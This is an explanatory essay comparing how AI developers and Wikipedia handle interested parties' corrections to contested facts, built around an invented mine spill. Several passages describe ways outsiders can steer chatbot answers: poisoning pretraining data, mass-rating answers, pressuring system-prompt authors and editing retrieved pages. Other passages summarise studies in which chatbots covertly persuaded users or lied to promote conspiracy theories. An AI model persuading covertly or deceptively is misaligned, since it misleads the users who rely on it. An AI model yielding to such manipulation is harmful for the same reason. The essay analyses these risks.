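# Correcting AI systems on contested facts: lessons from Wikipedia for handling interested parties

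## What does it mean to correct an AI system on a contested fact?

A contested fact is a factual claim on which organised or sizeable groups disagree, whether or not the evidence is balanced. Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about contested facts every day. Companies, governments, campaigners and private individuals ask the developers to change those answers, or try to change them without asking. They are interested parties, meaning that they gain or lose by what the answers contain. Some of the changes they want would make the answers more accurate and others would make them worse, and a developer often cannot tell which from the request alone.

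### One spill, four kinds of request

In an invented case, a waste pond at a copper mine leaks into a river in 2021. Some years later, a user asks a chatbot what happened. It replies briefly that 900,000 litres of contaminated water escaped, the regulator fined the mining firm, the firm cleaned the banks, and the river met the legal standard again within six weeks. The answer uses the word "incident" throughout. The firm and a group of downstream residents each write to the chatbot's developer to ask for changes.

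The firm first disputes the number. The regulator's final report gives 90,000 litres, and the larger figure comes from a news story with an extra zero. This is a plain error that anyone with the report can check, and it makes no difference that the firm has its own reasons for preferring the smaller figure.

The residents complain that the answer leaves out a university laboratory's tests of their wells, which found raised arsenic eight months after the leak. It also leaves out the firm's reply that the local rock contains arsenic anyway. Even if every sentence in the answer is true, a reader will think that any harm ended after six weeks. A developer can add the missing view without endorsing it.

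*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) separates invention from omission in a similar way. The researchers had a model write up arguments for and against controversial questions from a prepared list. They counted made-up arguments as hallucinations and dropped ones as coverage errors. In clear cases, given one faulty and one sound answer, their best detectors would rank the pair correctly about 95 times in 100 for hallucinations and about 90 for omissions. For subtler faults, such as half-dropped arguments or "consensus" turning into "unanimity", the figures fell to about 85 and 76. The researchers also had a list of what belonged in the answer, which nobody has for the spill.

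Suppose the developer corrects the number and adds the wells. The residents now want the arsenic covered first and at length, while the firm wants it in half a sentence at the end, pointing out that the regulator's report devotes one of its 200 pages to wells. Neither side alleges a false statement, so this is a disputed weighting. Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) rule calls the relevant standard due weight, which means giving a view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) describes due weight as no less important than neutral tone and often much harder to assess.

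The last dispute is over a word. The residents want to call the leak a "disaster", while the firm would keep "incident" or, preferably, change it to "release". Measuring arsenic in a laboratory cannot settle which word is right, because each implies a judgment about how bad the leak was and who should answer for it.

Weighting and wording matter even when every sentence is true. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes how a model can favour one side through selective caveats or tougher scrutiny of one set of ideas, and notes that users have trouble spotting this in any single response. A person who asks about one spill has nothing to compare the answer with.

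In practice, these requests also arrive together. A letter from the firm's lawyers will probably correct the number of litres, complain about proportion and ask for the firm's preferred noun. Being right about the litres makes the firm's other requests seem more credible. A developer who accepts or rejects the whole letter will get part of it wrong.

### How an answer comes about, and who can reach it

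Several stages produce a language model's answer about the spill, and an outsider can influence each of them. The model has no entry on the spill that someone could edit.

The first stage is pretraining. A developer collects a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict what comes next in it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. What the model learns about the river is spread across its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. An outsider can influence this stage by putting text where developers will collect it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) identifies public discussion pages, where anyone can post, as one such place.

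*Small edits, large models* (2026) gives two reasons why a single document among trillions of words may influence a model more than its length suggests. First, the builders of the known training collections give Wikipedia extra weight, about threefold in The Pile and two- to fivefold in RedPajama and Dolma. Second, the same information tends to reappear in news coverage, trade publications and press releases, and the repetitions push the model in the same direction. A mining firm with a press office is better placed to produce repetitions than a group of residents.

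A model fresh from pretraining is not much use for answering questions. In an example from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), a user asks for the capital of France, and the model may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on questions paired with good answers, and then on preference data, human or machine judgments of which answers are better. In the procedure Timoneda describes, people rank four to nine of the model's answers to a prompt. The developer trains a second model to predict the rankings, and adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

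Anyone whose judgments enter the preference data has some influence at this stage. Developers often collect feedback from ordinary users as well. If a developer trains on this feedback, the residents can all give a low rating to the answer that leaves out their wells, and the firm can ask its employees to give a low rating to the one that includes them.

Developers can also correct a model through written instructions. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, each setting out how the company wants its models to behave. Developers may also add a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before each conversation, and filters that block or alter answers. Timoneda points out that writing such rules means deciding which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. The dispute over the arsenic in the wells is mostly about that decision. Outsiders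 can influence these instructions by persuading or compelling the people who write them, with a letter, a lawsuit or a call from a minister. This route suits the powerful, since a developer can change a sentence in a system prompt without retraining the model.

In retrieval, the model looks up documents when it is asked a question. A chatbot with web access may find the Wikipedia article on the mine, or the firm's own page about the clean-up, and base its answer on that. Chang and colleagues valued retrieval because a developer who picks the sources gains fine control over the answers. Anyone who can alter those sources also gains some of that control, and an edit to the article can affect answers as soon as the chatbot next fetches the page.

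A correction at one stage may not hold at another. If the chatbot gets 90,000 litres from a web page but its weights still contain 900,000, the old figure can return whenever the chatbot answers without searching. The firm will not know why, because developers disclose only part of the process and, as Timoneda notes, outside observers usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

There is also no single answer to correct. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six chatbots, using scripted users who were identical except for their political identity. On abortion, GPT took a position and adjusted it towards each user's politics, while Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else. On climate change, where the evidence is ample, five of the six kept the same position whoever was asking. That is encouraging for well-settled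 facts, but the arsenic question is less settled. A manager at the firm and a resident could ask the same question about it and receive different answers, and each would then complain about a text the other had never seen. Timoneda also found that behaviour shifted between two releases of Grok, so a correction that works now may not last into the next version. Correcting a model therefore means changing how it tends to answer many phrasings of a question from many kinds of people, and then checking that the change lasts.

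### Capture and entrenchment

People with a stake in a contested fact often know the most about it, so the simplest policy, ignoring them all, fails. The firm has the pond's level gauges, the pump logs and the engineers who were on shift. The residents know when the water began to smell, and they paid for the well tests because it was their water. People with no stake rarely have a reason to measure anything, and a developer's employee several thousand miles away may never have heard of the river.

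Interested parties have real knowledge, but they choose which parts of it to share. The firm will send the gauge reading that helps it and may withhold the one that doesn't. Wikipedia's editors distinguish between bias and unreliability. Johnson and colleagues explain that a source with a particular viewpoint does not necessarily misrepresent facts; a government document may present only the official line and still be highly reliable on the government's position. Similarly, the firm's statement is good evidence of the firm's position, fair evidence of the volume if the logs come with it, and weak evidence about anyone's health. A party's interest is therefore a reason to check its claim and ask what other evidence it has.

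A developer who turns such parties away keeps the extra zero and leaves out the wells. This is entrenchment, in which an error or slant persists because the safeguards also keep out valid corrections. A developer who gives in to them risks capture, in which a party controls content, or the rules for content, for its own ends. Accepting the firm's figure for the volume is not capture, since the figure is right. It would be capture if the firm could also decide the wording about the arsenic, or if it persuaded the developer to adopt a general rule that only regulators' reports count as evidence on pollution.

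Reducing one of these risks tends to raise the other. Suppose a developer receives 100 requests about mines and spills, of which 60 are valid. The staff don't know which ones are valid, so they judge each request by the quality of the evidence attached. Under a lenient standard, they accept 54 of the valid requests and 16 of the 40 bad ones. Under a strict standard, they accept 30 of the valid requests and only 2 of the bad ones. The strict standard prevents 14 bad changes but leaves 24 more errors uncorrected. As long as some valid and bad requests look alike, a stricter standard will reject more of both. Only a better way of telling them apart can reduce both bad changes and uncorrected errors, and that takes time and expertise.

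A strict standard of evidence is also harder for some parties to meet than for others. If the developer requires a published report, the firm can commission one from a consultancy, while the residents have only a laboratory's letter and a bill. A strict standard also protects whatever account is already in place. If the firm shaped the early coverage from which the model learned, the safeguards entrench the firm's version and make it harder for the residents to correct.

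### What is at stake for readers

Few people so far depend on chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on an international survey, found that 10 percent of respondents used them for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and that 1 percent called them their main source. Among users, 44 percent trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. A third of users had asked a chatbot how reliable a news source was. A reader who doubts the mining firm's press release may therefore ask the chatbot whether to believe it, and an error in its answer does more damage than an error in one article among several.

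Many of these readers do not routinely click through to the sources behind a chatbot's answer. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories, 4 percent of respondents said they always or often did so, but that figure includes people who never use chatbots for news. Among chatbot users, the share was 42 percent, according to an account of the research by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). These figures are self-reported, so the true share could be higher or lower.

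How far a slanted answer moves opinion is a separate question, and the best field evidence is fairly reassuring. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to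 persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force on its users.

So a firm that managed to tilt a chatbot's wording might change few settled minds. But the experiment's participants already held views that the chatbot was working against. The experiment did not test people without a prior view, such as someone who asks how much water escaped from a pond, who usually has no figure in mind and will accept the one on the screen. A small effect can also matter if the audience is large enough. A shift of one percentage point among ten million users, if it held, would be 100,000 people.

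The 21 points also matter, because some readers do seek out an argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found across four experiments with 6,923 people that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. They traced the advantage to how quickly the systems supply large quantities of information, so it matters a good deal whether that information is right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models, which were allowed to lie, could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the misleading ones as more informative. Instructing the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced the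 misleading effect, and later corrections reversed it. Readers therefore can't be relied on to catch a developer's mistakes, but the developer's decisions about accuracy do affect them.

### Why compare with Wikipedia

Wikipedia turned 25 in January 2026, and for most of its history its volunteer editors have dealt with firms and residents like these, who want a number changed, a view added, a paragraph shortened or a noun replaced. The site publicly archives old versions of its articles and the editors' arguments about them. AI developers publish far less about how they build and adjust their models, so we can learn much more from Wikipedia's disputes than from theirs.

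Wikipedia and AI systems are also connected. Wikipedia carries extra weight in training collections, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity are partners of Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the commercial service that supplies Wikipedia's data to large users. A party that wins an argument on Wikipedia may therefore also change what chatbots tell people. The comparison is limited, though, because everyone who opens the article on the mine in a given language sees the same text and can object to it publicly, whereas a chatbot's answers are private and vary from person to person.

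## How does Wikipedia decide what to say about a disputed matter?

Wikipedia's editors try to describe disputes without settling them. Their main rule for this, the neutral point of view (NPOV), dates from February 2001 and is English Wikipedia's oldest policy, according to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* by the editor Risker (2026). Under the official definition, quoted in Johnson and colleagues' guidance for researchers, editors should represent every significant view on a topic that has appeared in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias." Editors cannot agree to override the policy, but they do have to agree on what it means for a particular article.

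### One sentence, step by step

Suppose the article on the copper mine contains this sentence, written by an editor who lives downstream:

> In 2021 a reckless disaster at the mine released, according to the regulator, 90,000 litres of contaminated water and poisoned the wells downstream, although the firm claims that the arsenic is natural.

"Reckless disaster" is an opinion. Under NPOV, an editor may not state an opinion in Wikipedia's own voice but may report who holds it. If a newspaper quotes the residents calling the leak a disaster, the editor can report as fact that they called it one. The attribution must be specific, so an editor can't write "Many people call it a disaster" unless a published survey supports it. An editor can also leave out the judgment and give the facts behind it, such as the fine.

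"Poisoned the wells" is a factual claim, but it is seriously contested because reliable sources disagree about where the arsenic came from. The editor therefore has to present the leak and the local rock as competing explanations without choosing between them.

"According to the regulator" has the opposite fault. The firm, the regulator and the residents now all accept the figure of 90,000 litres, but the attribution makes it look like one party's version. Editors should state uncontested facts directly. The word "claims" is a smaller problem of the same kind because it hints that the firm is lying, which "said" does not.

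The editor must then show how prominent each view is. Suppose there are twelve reliable sources on the spill. All twelve cover the river and the clean-up, while three also discuss the wells and give both explanations for the arsenic. The wells deserve a mention, but after the river and at less length. The passage now reads:

> In 2021 a waste pond at the mine leaked 90,000 litres of contaminated water into the river. The regulator fined the firm, and the river met the legal standard again within six weeks. Eight months after the leak, a university laboratory found raised arsenic levels in wells downstream. Residents called the leak a disaster and blamed it for the arsenic. The firm said the arsenic came from the local rock.

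Neither the firm nor the residents would have written this, but both could probably accept it. In the original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, co-founder Jimmy Wales aimed for text that supporters and opponents could both accept, apart from the ideologues who will accept only their own version.

### Tone and due weight

Johnson and colleagues divide NPOV into tone and due weight. Replacing "reckless" and "claims" changed the tone, while the decision to give the wells two sentences at the end concerned due weight.

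A reader can judge tone from the page alone. Participants did this in a study covered by Bayer and Bri (2026), in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, when they picked AI edits as more neutral than human ones. To judge due weight, a reader also has to know what reliable sources contain that the article leaves out. The policy has no formula for this. In the example, three of the twelve sources, or 25 percent, discuss the wells. If eighteen more outlets print short reports based on the firm's press release about the clean-up, the share falls to 10 percent, although the reports add no new information about the arsenic. A careful editor would discount those eighteen reports, but first has to notice that they are copies. Editors also have to decide whether a 200-page report by the regulator counts for more than a newspaper column.

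An editor can give a view too much or too little weight through the number of words, the amount of detail, the order of paragraphs, a heading or a photograph. Moving all the complaints into a separate "Controversy" section can make the rest of the article look undisputed.

A harsh article can still follow Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, so the firm can't prove bias just by showing that the article makes it look bad. According to Johnson and colleagues, the policy calls for an impartial summary of the sources, which may themselves be very positive or very negative. If all twelve sources condemned the firm's safety record, a gentle article would be biased.

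Editors decide which views to include using a rough test that Wales posted to a mailing list in September 2003. If a majority holds a view, it should be easy to support from commonly accepted reference works. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent adherents. A view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in its own article, even if it is true and its author can prove it. The article on the Earth therefore does not mention modern believers in a flat Earth, who have a separate article. Likewise, the article on the mine would not mention a blogger who thinks the regulator invented the spill.

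Editors consider how common a view is in reliable sources, not among themselves or the public. If the residents collected 50,000 signatures, the article still wouldn't give their view more space unless newspapers or researchers took up the matter. This protects an article against whoever can mobilise the most people. It also means that someone with a correct but unpublished finding has to wait, a drawback Wales openly accepts in his test.

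### Which sources count

Two other policies support NPOV. Verifiability requires that readers be able to check what an article contains against a reliable published source, even if the editor is sure it is true. Quotations, contentious statements about living or recently dead people, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge need an inline citation. The ban on original research keeps out facts, theories and conclusions that no reliable source has published. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, wrote the early version of that ban, and he explains in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that he meant it to keep out the sort of new theory that needs peer review.

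These policies are a serious obstacle for the residents. Their laboratory's letter is unpublished, so an editor cannot use it until a source such as the regional newspaper reports the results. An editor also cannot combine the firm's pump logs, a map of the groundwater and the arsenic readings to conclude that the leak reached the wells. Even if the reasoning is excellent, a hydrologist would have to publish it first. Without these policies, though, volunteers with no particular training would have to judge the science, and the firm could send them its own calculations.

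The answer then depends on which sources editors consider reliable. They usually judge a source for a particular use. A newspaper may be good enough for the date of a court hearing but too weak for a medical claim, where English Wikipedia's standards are stricter. When editors disagree, they can take the question to the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, where anyone can read current and past arguments. Since 2018, a list has summarised the results for often-discussed sources, classing them as generally reliable, marginal, generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. Editors generally may not use deprecated sources, with narrow exceptions. Blacklisting is mainly a response to persistent abuse, such as spammed links.

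The *Daily Mail* became the first deprecated source in February 2017, after editors pointed to poor fact-checking and fabrication. They may still cite it as a source on itself. Some ratings cover only one subject or period. Editors rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020 and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing AI-generated articles full of errors.

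The list rates sources without strictly approving or forbidding them, and Johnson and colleagues stress that its ratings are flexible. Even so, once editors judge a source unreliable, the median time it stays in an article falls by two-thirds.

Editors may not reject a source for bias alone, but are supposed to balance its slant with other sources in proportion to their weight. In their first major discussion of Fox News, in 2010, editors found it politically biased but generally reliable. From 2020 they downgraded its coverage of science and politics, at least in principle because it was inaccurate rather than because it was biased. Among other things, they cited its reports of "no-go zones" in British cities and the way it had played down the COVID-19 pandemic. The later decisions did not cover its local affiliates.

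That line was harder to draw for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia rated the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The editor who summed up the discussion cited uncorrected misinformation and the ADL's role as a pro-Israeli advocate. Wikipedia still rated it generally reliable on other topics, including hate groups in the United States. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations also criticised the decision. The editors had tried to separate what an interested party knows from what it wants, as a developer reading the mining firm's letter must, but many people on the losing side saw only a judgment against them.

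### Sanger's objection

Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and has criticised it for years. According to a draft article for The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, the site's editors generally deride or disregard his opinions. But his argument against the neutrality policy is worth considering on its merits. He makes it most fully in *Revive the original neutrality policy*, one of the "Nine Theses on Wikipedia" he published in autumn 2025.

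Sanger considers an article neutral if a reader cannot tell which side its authors are on. His January 2002 draft of the neutrality policy forbade articles to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Today, an article may describe a theory as false or fringe in Wikipedia's own voice if reliable sources agree that it is.

He objects that people who disagree about the facts usually also disagree about whom to trust. An editor who decides which sources are reliable, then divides the space according to their content, has settled much of the dispute before considering neutrality. In practice, universities, large news organisations and international bodies decide which views count as significant. People who distrust those institutions find their views omitted or dismissed under a label such as "pseudoscience". The editors can honestly believe that their procedure is neutral because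 they introduced the bias earlier, when they chose the sources.

Sanger believes in objective truth and would let an article report that astronomers regard the flat-Earth theory as pseudoscience. He thinks the article should attribute that judgment to the astronomers and leave readers to decide whether to accept it.

One of his better examples is the origin of COVID-19. In the pandemic's first years, Wikipedia's articles either left out the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory or called it a conspiracy theory. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* (2026), he points out that the article on the theory still stated, in Wikipedia's own voice, that there was no evidence of laboratory involvement, although the FBI and the US Department of Energy disagreed. The article may turn out to be right, but while the question was open, it would have been safer to attribute the judgment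 to named virologists than to present it as fact.

In the Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026), Sanger traces the campaign against "undue weight" to August 2005, the labelling of theories as fringe to February 2009, the warning about "false balance" to August 2011 and the table of rated sources to July 2018. Readers can check how much changed by consulting an early text of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which contains his sentence about insinuation.

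| | Early text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Taking sides | Articles may not state, imply or insinuate that one side is correct | Articles may not take sides, but editors state uncontested facts directly and identify fringe views as fringe |
| Basis for dividing space | A view's share among experts, or among "the concerned parties" | A view's prominence in reliable sources |
| Very small minorities | Less space in general articles, ample space on their own pages | Usually no space outside articles about them |
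| Tone | Sympathetic, treating every position as at least plausible | Impartial, neither endorsing nor rejecting |
| Equal validity | Not required for repugnant views; pseudoscience not on a par with science | Not required for minority or fringe views |

Sanger is right that the policy changed. It no longer bans insinuation or requires every position to sound plausible. A view's weight now depends on reliable sources rather than on experts and concerned parties.

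But the early text already included due weight. It required editors to divide space in proportion to support, because giving a tiny minority equal attention would mislead readers about how widely each view was held. Sanger's own proposal now departs from this by making equal space for competing views the general rule, with proportional space as an imperfect fallback. He also wants Wikipedia to call a claim false only when everyone agrees that it is. The early text was less strict, letting editors state as fact anything about which there was "no serious dispute" and leaving them to decide which disputes were serious.

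The change in how editors measure support makes it harder for interested parties to take control of an article directly, but it gives more power to whoever rates the sources. In an argument about a mining firm's spill, the firm and every resident with a well are "concerned parties." Under the early wording, either could have asked for space in proportion to its numbers, but under the current wording they have to show that reliable sources take their view seriously.

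### The reply from false balance

Defenders of due weight reply to Sanger that equal space would constantly produce false balance, which means presenting a marginal view as if it were well supported. A few dozen climate scientists out of tens of thousands dispute that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. An article that gave them half the page would mislead most readers about what scientists think, even if every statement in it were accurate and attributed.

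Naming one person on each side has a similar effect. The policy's example of this is a sentence saying that Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a programme of extermination and David Irving disputes it. It attributes both positions correctly, but makes a dispute between nearly all historians and a handful of deniers look like a disagreement between two men.

Equal space would also reward anyone who can manufacture a dispute. If every objection got half the paragraph, the mining firm would only have to pay a consultant to object. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies have benefited in this way when journalists gave both sides equal space.

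Sanger answers that editors can't call a balance "false" without declaring one side true. But an editor can report that 95 of 100 hydrologists accept an explanation, and give it most of the space, without saying that the 95 are right. The early policy likewise gave views proportional space without picking a winner. Sanger's objection is stronger when editors go further and say in Wikipedia's own voice which side is right.

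Even there, attributing everything would not be neutral. Johnson and colleagues give "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" as an example of biased wording, because it presents a fact as an opinion. Sanger's remedy would mislead readers about the shape of the Earth, but on a question that competent people still dispute, attribution adds only a few words and guards against a mistake that is embarrassing to correct. His case for attribution is therefore much better than his case for equal space, and it is strongest for disputes that are still developing.

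### Who decides which sources are reliable?

Sanger and his opponents agree that the system's main weakness is that the outcome depends on who rates the sources. Heather Ford, a communications professor at UTS in Sydney whose views are far from Sanger's, defends neutrality as an ideal and thinks that most of Wikipedia's critics simply dislike what they read there. But in *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025), she writes that people can often debate what makes a source reliable and what counts as a consensus among sources.

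Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, which English Wikipedia's editors have deprecated. Two groups of editors could both follow the definition of NPOV word for word and still write articles that contradict each other because they started from different sources.

The founders and the editors have also clashed over whose views count. In November 2025 Wales complained on the discussion page of the article "Gaza genocide" that it stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide, although this was highly contested. Editors answered that the wording came from long discussions. One asked why the views of governments and commentators should weigh as much as those of the United Nations and human rights scholars. Wales replied that this was necessary for neutrality, since major governments, analysts and NGOs were all part of the debate. The early policy had allowed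 editors to weigh a view by its support among the parties to the debate, as Wales wanted, or among experts, as the editor wanted. The draft article for The Signpost quotes this exchange, but Wales warned its writers that the draft might misrepresent his views.

Sanger would resolve such cases by limiting what editors may decide. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, he separates the question of whether Israel committed genocide from the question of how an article should describe the different views on it, and he would let editors settle only the second. This would stop a majority of editors from declaring one view correct. His version of neutrality would also allow more sources, including blogs and social media posts, but he accepts that an encyclopedia cannot include every crank, so editors would still have to judge whose views are worth describing and at what length.

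The same difficulty affects attempts to measure Wikipedia's neutrality from outside. In guidance for researchers issued in 2025 by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, Johnson and colleagues explain that nobody can assess an article's neutrality in isolation. A researcher has to compare the article with a baseline, which is some other representation of the same information, and distinguish slant that editors introduced from slant that was already in the published sources. The advice is sound but incomplete. A researcher who uses Wikipedia's reliable sources as the baseline can check whether editors summarised them fairly, but not whether they picked the right ones. If the baseline is anything else, editors will object that the study measured something other than NPOV. Studies of Wikipedia's political slant run into this problem.

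Ford, who once served on the Foundation's advisory board, objected that the draft of this guidance treated Wikipedia's definition of neutrality as the only valid one. The draft also suggested that articles become more neutral over time, but she points out that political fights and coordinated attacks can make them worse. Her larger worry was that the Foundation, which is an interested party in this research, influences which studies get funding and access to internal data, so its advice on how to study Wikipedia is hard to ignore.

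A common rule for all language editions would not remove the difficulty either. In June 2026 a working group proposed a short global standard for neutral point of view (NPOV), mainly for small editions without the time to write their own policies. Risker explains that English Wikipedia already meets it and would not have to change. The proposal requires articles to reflect the range of knowledge in "reliable published sources" and bars editors from overriding neutrality by consensus, but it does not settle who judges reliability. One editor commented that Wikipedia's consensus-building often ends up as a vote anyway, with different results in different editions.

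The mining firm could therefore challenge a source, which would draw less attention than arguing about arsenic. Suppose that the regional newspaper did the original reporting on the wells and the other two sources rely on it. If the firm persuaded editors at the noticeboard that the newspaper is unreliable on environmental matters, they might remove the wells from the article even if nobody disputed the laboratory's results. If the newspaper really is careless, the firm's complaint would be a good correction, so editors would have to judge it on the newspaper's record and not on the firm's motives.

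## What does Wikipedia do about editors with a stake in the answer?

Wikipedia lets interested parties take part, but it asks them to disclose their interest and restricts them in stages if they misbehave. An editor has a conflict of interest when their changes could serve an outside role or relationship they have. The mining firm's press officer has one, and so does a resident who is suing the firm over her well. Neither breaks a rule by having a conflict, and both may point out errors, but the rules govern how they do so.

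### From disclosure to a site ban

Wikipedia first asks editors with a stake to disclose it. Since 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required anyone who edits for pay to name their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. The press officer could do this on her user page, which describes her account. Wikipedia's guidelines also ask people with an unpaid interest, such as the resident, to declare it.

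An honest newcomer who discloses a stake gives up some privacy. The resident reveals roughly where she lives, on a site that archives nearly everything. Other editors check the press officer's changes more closely than those of someone who kept quiet. Openness can also cause trouble years later. One editor involved in a 2009 case about Scientology had used a real name, believing that published experts should edit openly. After the case drew press attention, the editor wrote of greatly regretting that decision, in a statement preserved in Wikipedia's arbitration requests archive (2009).

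Wikipedia also discourages people with a conflict of interest from changing an article themselves, apart from trivial repairs. They propose changes on the article's talk page, where editors discuss the text, and an editor with no stake decides. If the article had the wrong figure for the spill, the press officer would quote the sentence, write out the correction and cite the page of the regulator's report. A volunteer could check that in a few minutes. If she asked for the arsenic to take up half a sentence, the volunteer would have to read all twelve sources and might hear only her side.

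The main drawback is delay. No volunteer has to answer, so a request can sit for weeks while readers see the wrong number. A less scrupulous press officer could change it anonymously in ten seconds, and probably nobody would object because the new number is right.

The next restriction applies to reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's change. Administrators, the volunteers with the power to block accounts, will normally block an editor who makes more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. In some disputed areas the limit is one. The limit applies even when the editor is right, with a few exceptions such as removing obvious vandalism. A resident who restores the well tests four times in an afternoon because a stranger keeps deleting them has broken a rule she has probably never heard of. The limit also applies to each person separately, so three of the firm's employees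 could make nine reverts while the resident could make only three. Wikipedia forbids editors from teaming up like this, but someone has to prove that they did.

In the most disputed areas, including the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, nobody may edit an article until their account is 30 days old and has made 500 edits. Newcomers can still request a specific correction on the talk page. An index of the Arbitration Committee's restrictions already listed this rule in 2024, although The Times of Israel, in *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*, described it as new in January 2025. The Committee had also banned an editor partly for encouraging others to game the rule, according to the Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System*.

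The rule keeps out new accounts created for a single argument, but it also demands more of an honest newcomer than any other measure does. At five minutes an edit, 500 edits take about 42 hours. If the rule covered the mine, the resident would have to spend a working week editing other subjects before she could add a sentence about her own river, while the press officer could be paid for the same hours. Administrators can also enforce the rule strictly. One of the Committee's clerks held that a newcomer breaks it merely by starting a draft article in the area, as Bri (2025) notes in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, a report for The Signpost.

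A topic ban forbids someone to edit anything about a named subject, usually including talk pages and passages in other articles. A site ban covers the whole of Wikipedia. Both often last until the editor wins an appeal, and the Committee commonly makes people wait a year before appealing. Honest newcomers seldom receive either ban. A topic ban still lets an editor write about other subjects, but the resident joined to write about the river, so for her it would amount to a site ban.

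### Why the Arbitration Committee leaves content alone

The Arbitration Committee is an elected panel of 15 editors who serve two-year terms and make binding rulings on conduct on English Wikipedia. It takes disputes that nothing else has settled. It decides whether editors have behaved badly, for instance by insulting people, running several accounts or misrepresenting sources, but not what an article should say. If the dispute about the mine came before it, the Committee could ban the press officer for using a second account, but it would leave other editors to decide where the arsenic came from.

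The Committee has good reason to rule only on conduct. If it had power over content, interested parties would want to capture it, because eight friendly votes out of fifteen could settle any disputed article. Its members are also volunteers with no particular training in hydrology or history. Under the current rule, the winners of a case still have to persuade other editors about the text. But a ruling can be fair to everyone involved and leave the article wrong. If the resident and the press officer both behave badly, the Committee can ban them both, and the well tests may stay out of the article.

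Conduct and content are also hard to separate. In *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025), Tamzin Hadasa Kelly, an administrator who helped draft one of the Committee's measures in 2025, gave the Jewish Journal the example of an administrator who blocks someone for adding disinformation. The administrator is judging that person's conduct, but has also decided that the information is false.

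Misuse of sources is easier to judge. Suppose an editor writes that the leak did not affect the wells and cites page 40 of the regulator's report, where the regulator says it never tested them. An arbitrator who knows nothing about arsenic can still see that page 40 does not support the sentence.

### The Church of Scientology's computers

The Committee had ruled on Scientology-related disputes in 2005, 2006 and 2007. The fourth case took nearly six months, longer than any before it. Administrators presented evidence that several accounts were editing from the Church of Scientology's computers to promote the Church. On 28 May 2009 the arbitrators voted 10 to 1 to block all network addresses that the Church and its associates owned or operated. Administrators were to treat them like open proxies, relay computers that let people hide where they are editing from. AGK and Ross (2009), in *End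 of Scientology arbitration brings blocks, media coverage*, describe this as the first time Wikipedia had blocked an entire organisation.

Scientologists could still edit Wikipedia from home unless they were under a personal sanction, and anyone who wanted to edit from a Church building could request an exemption, so the many newspapers that reported that Wikipedia had banned Scientology were wrong. The Committee also sanctioned critics of Scientology. It found that both factions abruptly reverted edits without trying to keep what was good in them, and that some well-known critics had cited their own or each other's self-published material. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Wikipedia bans Scientology writers*, reported that the Committee thought both camps deserved punishment.

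The writer Evgeny Morozov objected that the block made Wikipedia's editors look certain that no good idea could come from Scientology's headquarters. This would be a strong objection to a rule against the Church's claims, but the Committee blocked a set of computers, and did so after earlier rulings had failed to end the dispute. The block's effect on valid corrections is more worrying. Karin Pouw, a Church spokeswoman, denied knowing of any coordinated effort and said that the article on Scientology still contained "gross inaccuracies". She may have been wrong, but if the article had misstated even a simple fact, such as the opening date of a church, the staff with the records would have needed permission to correct it from their work computers.

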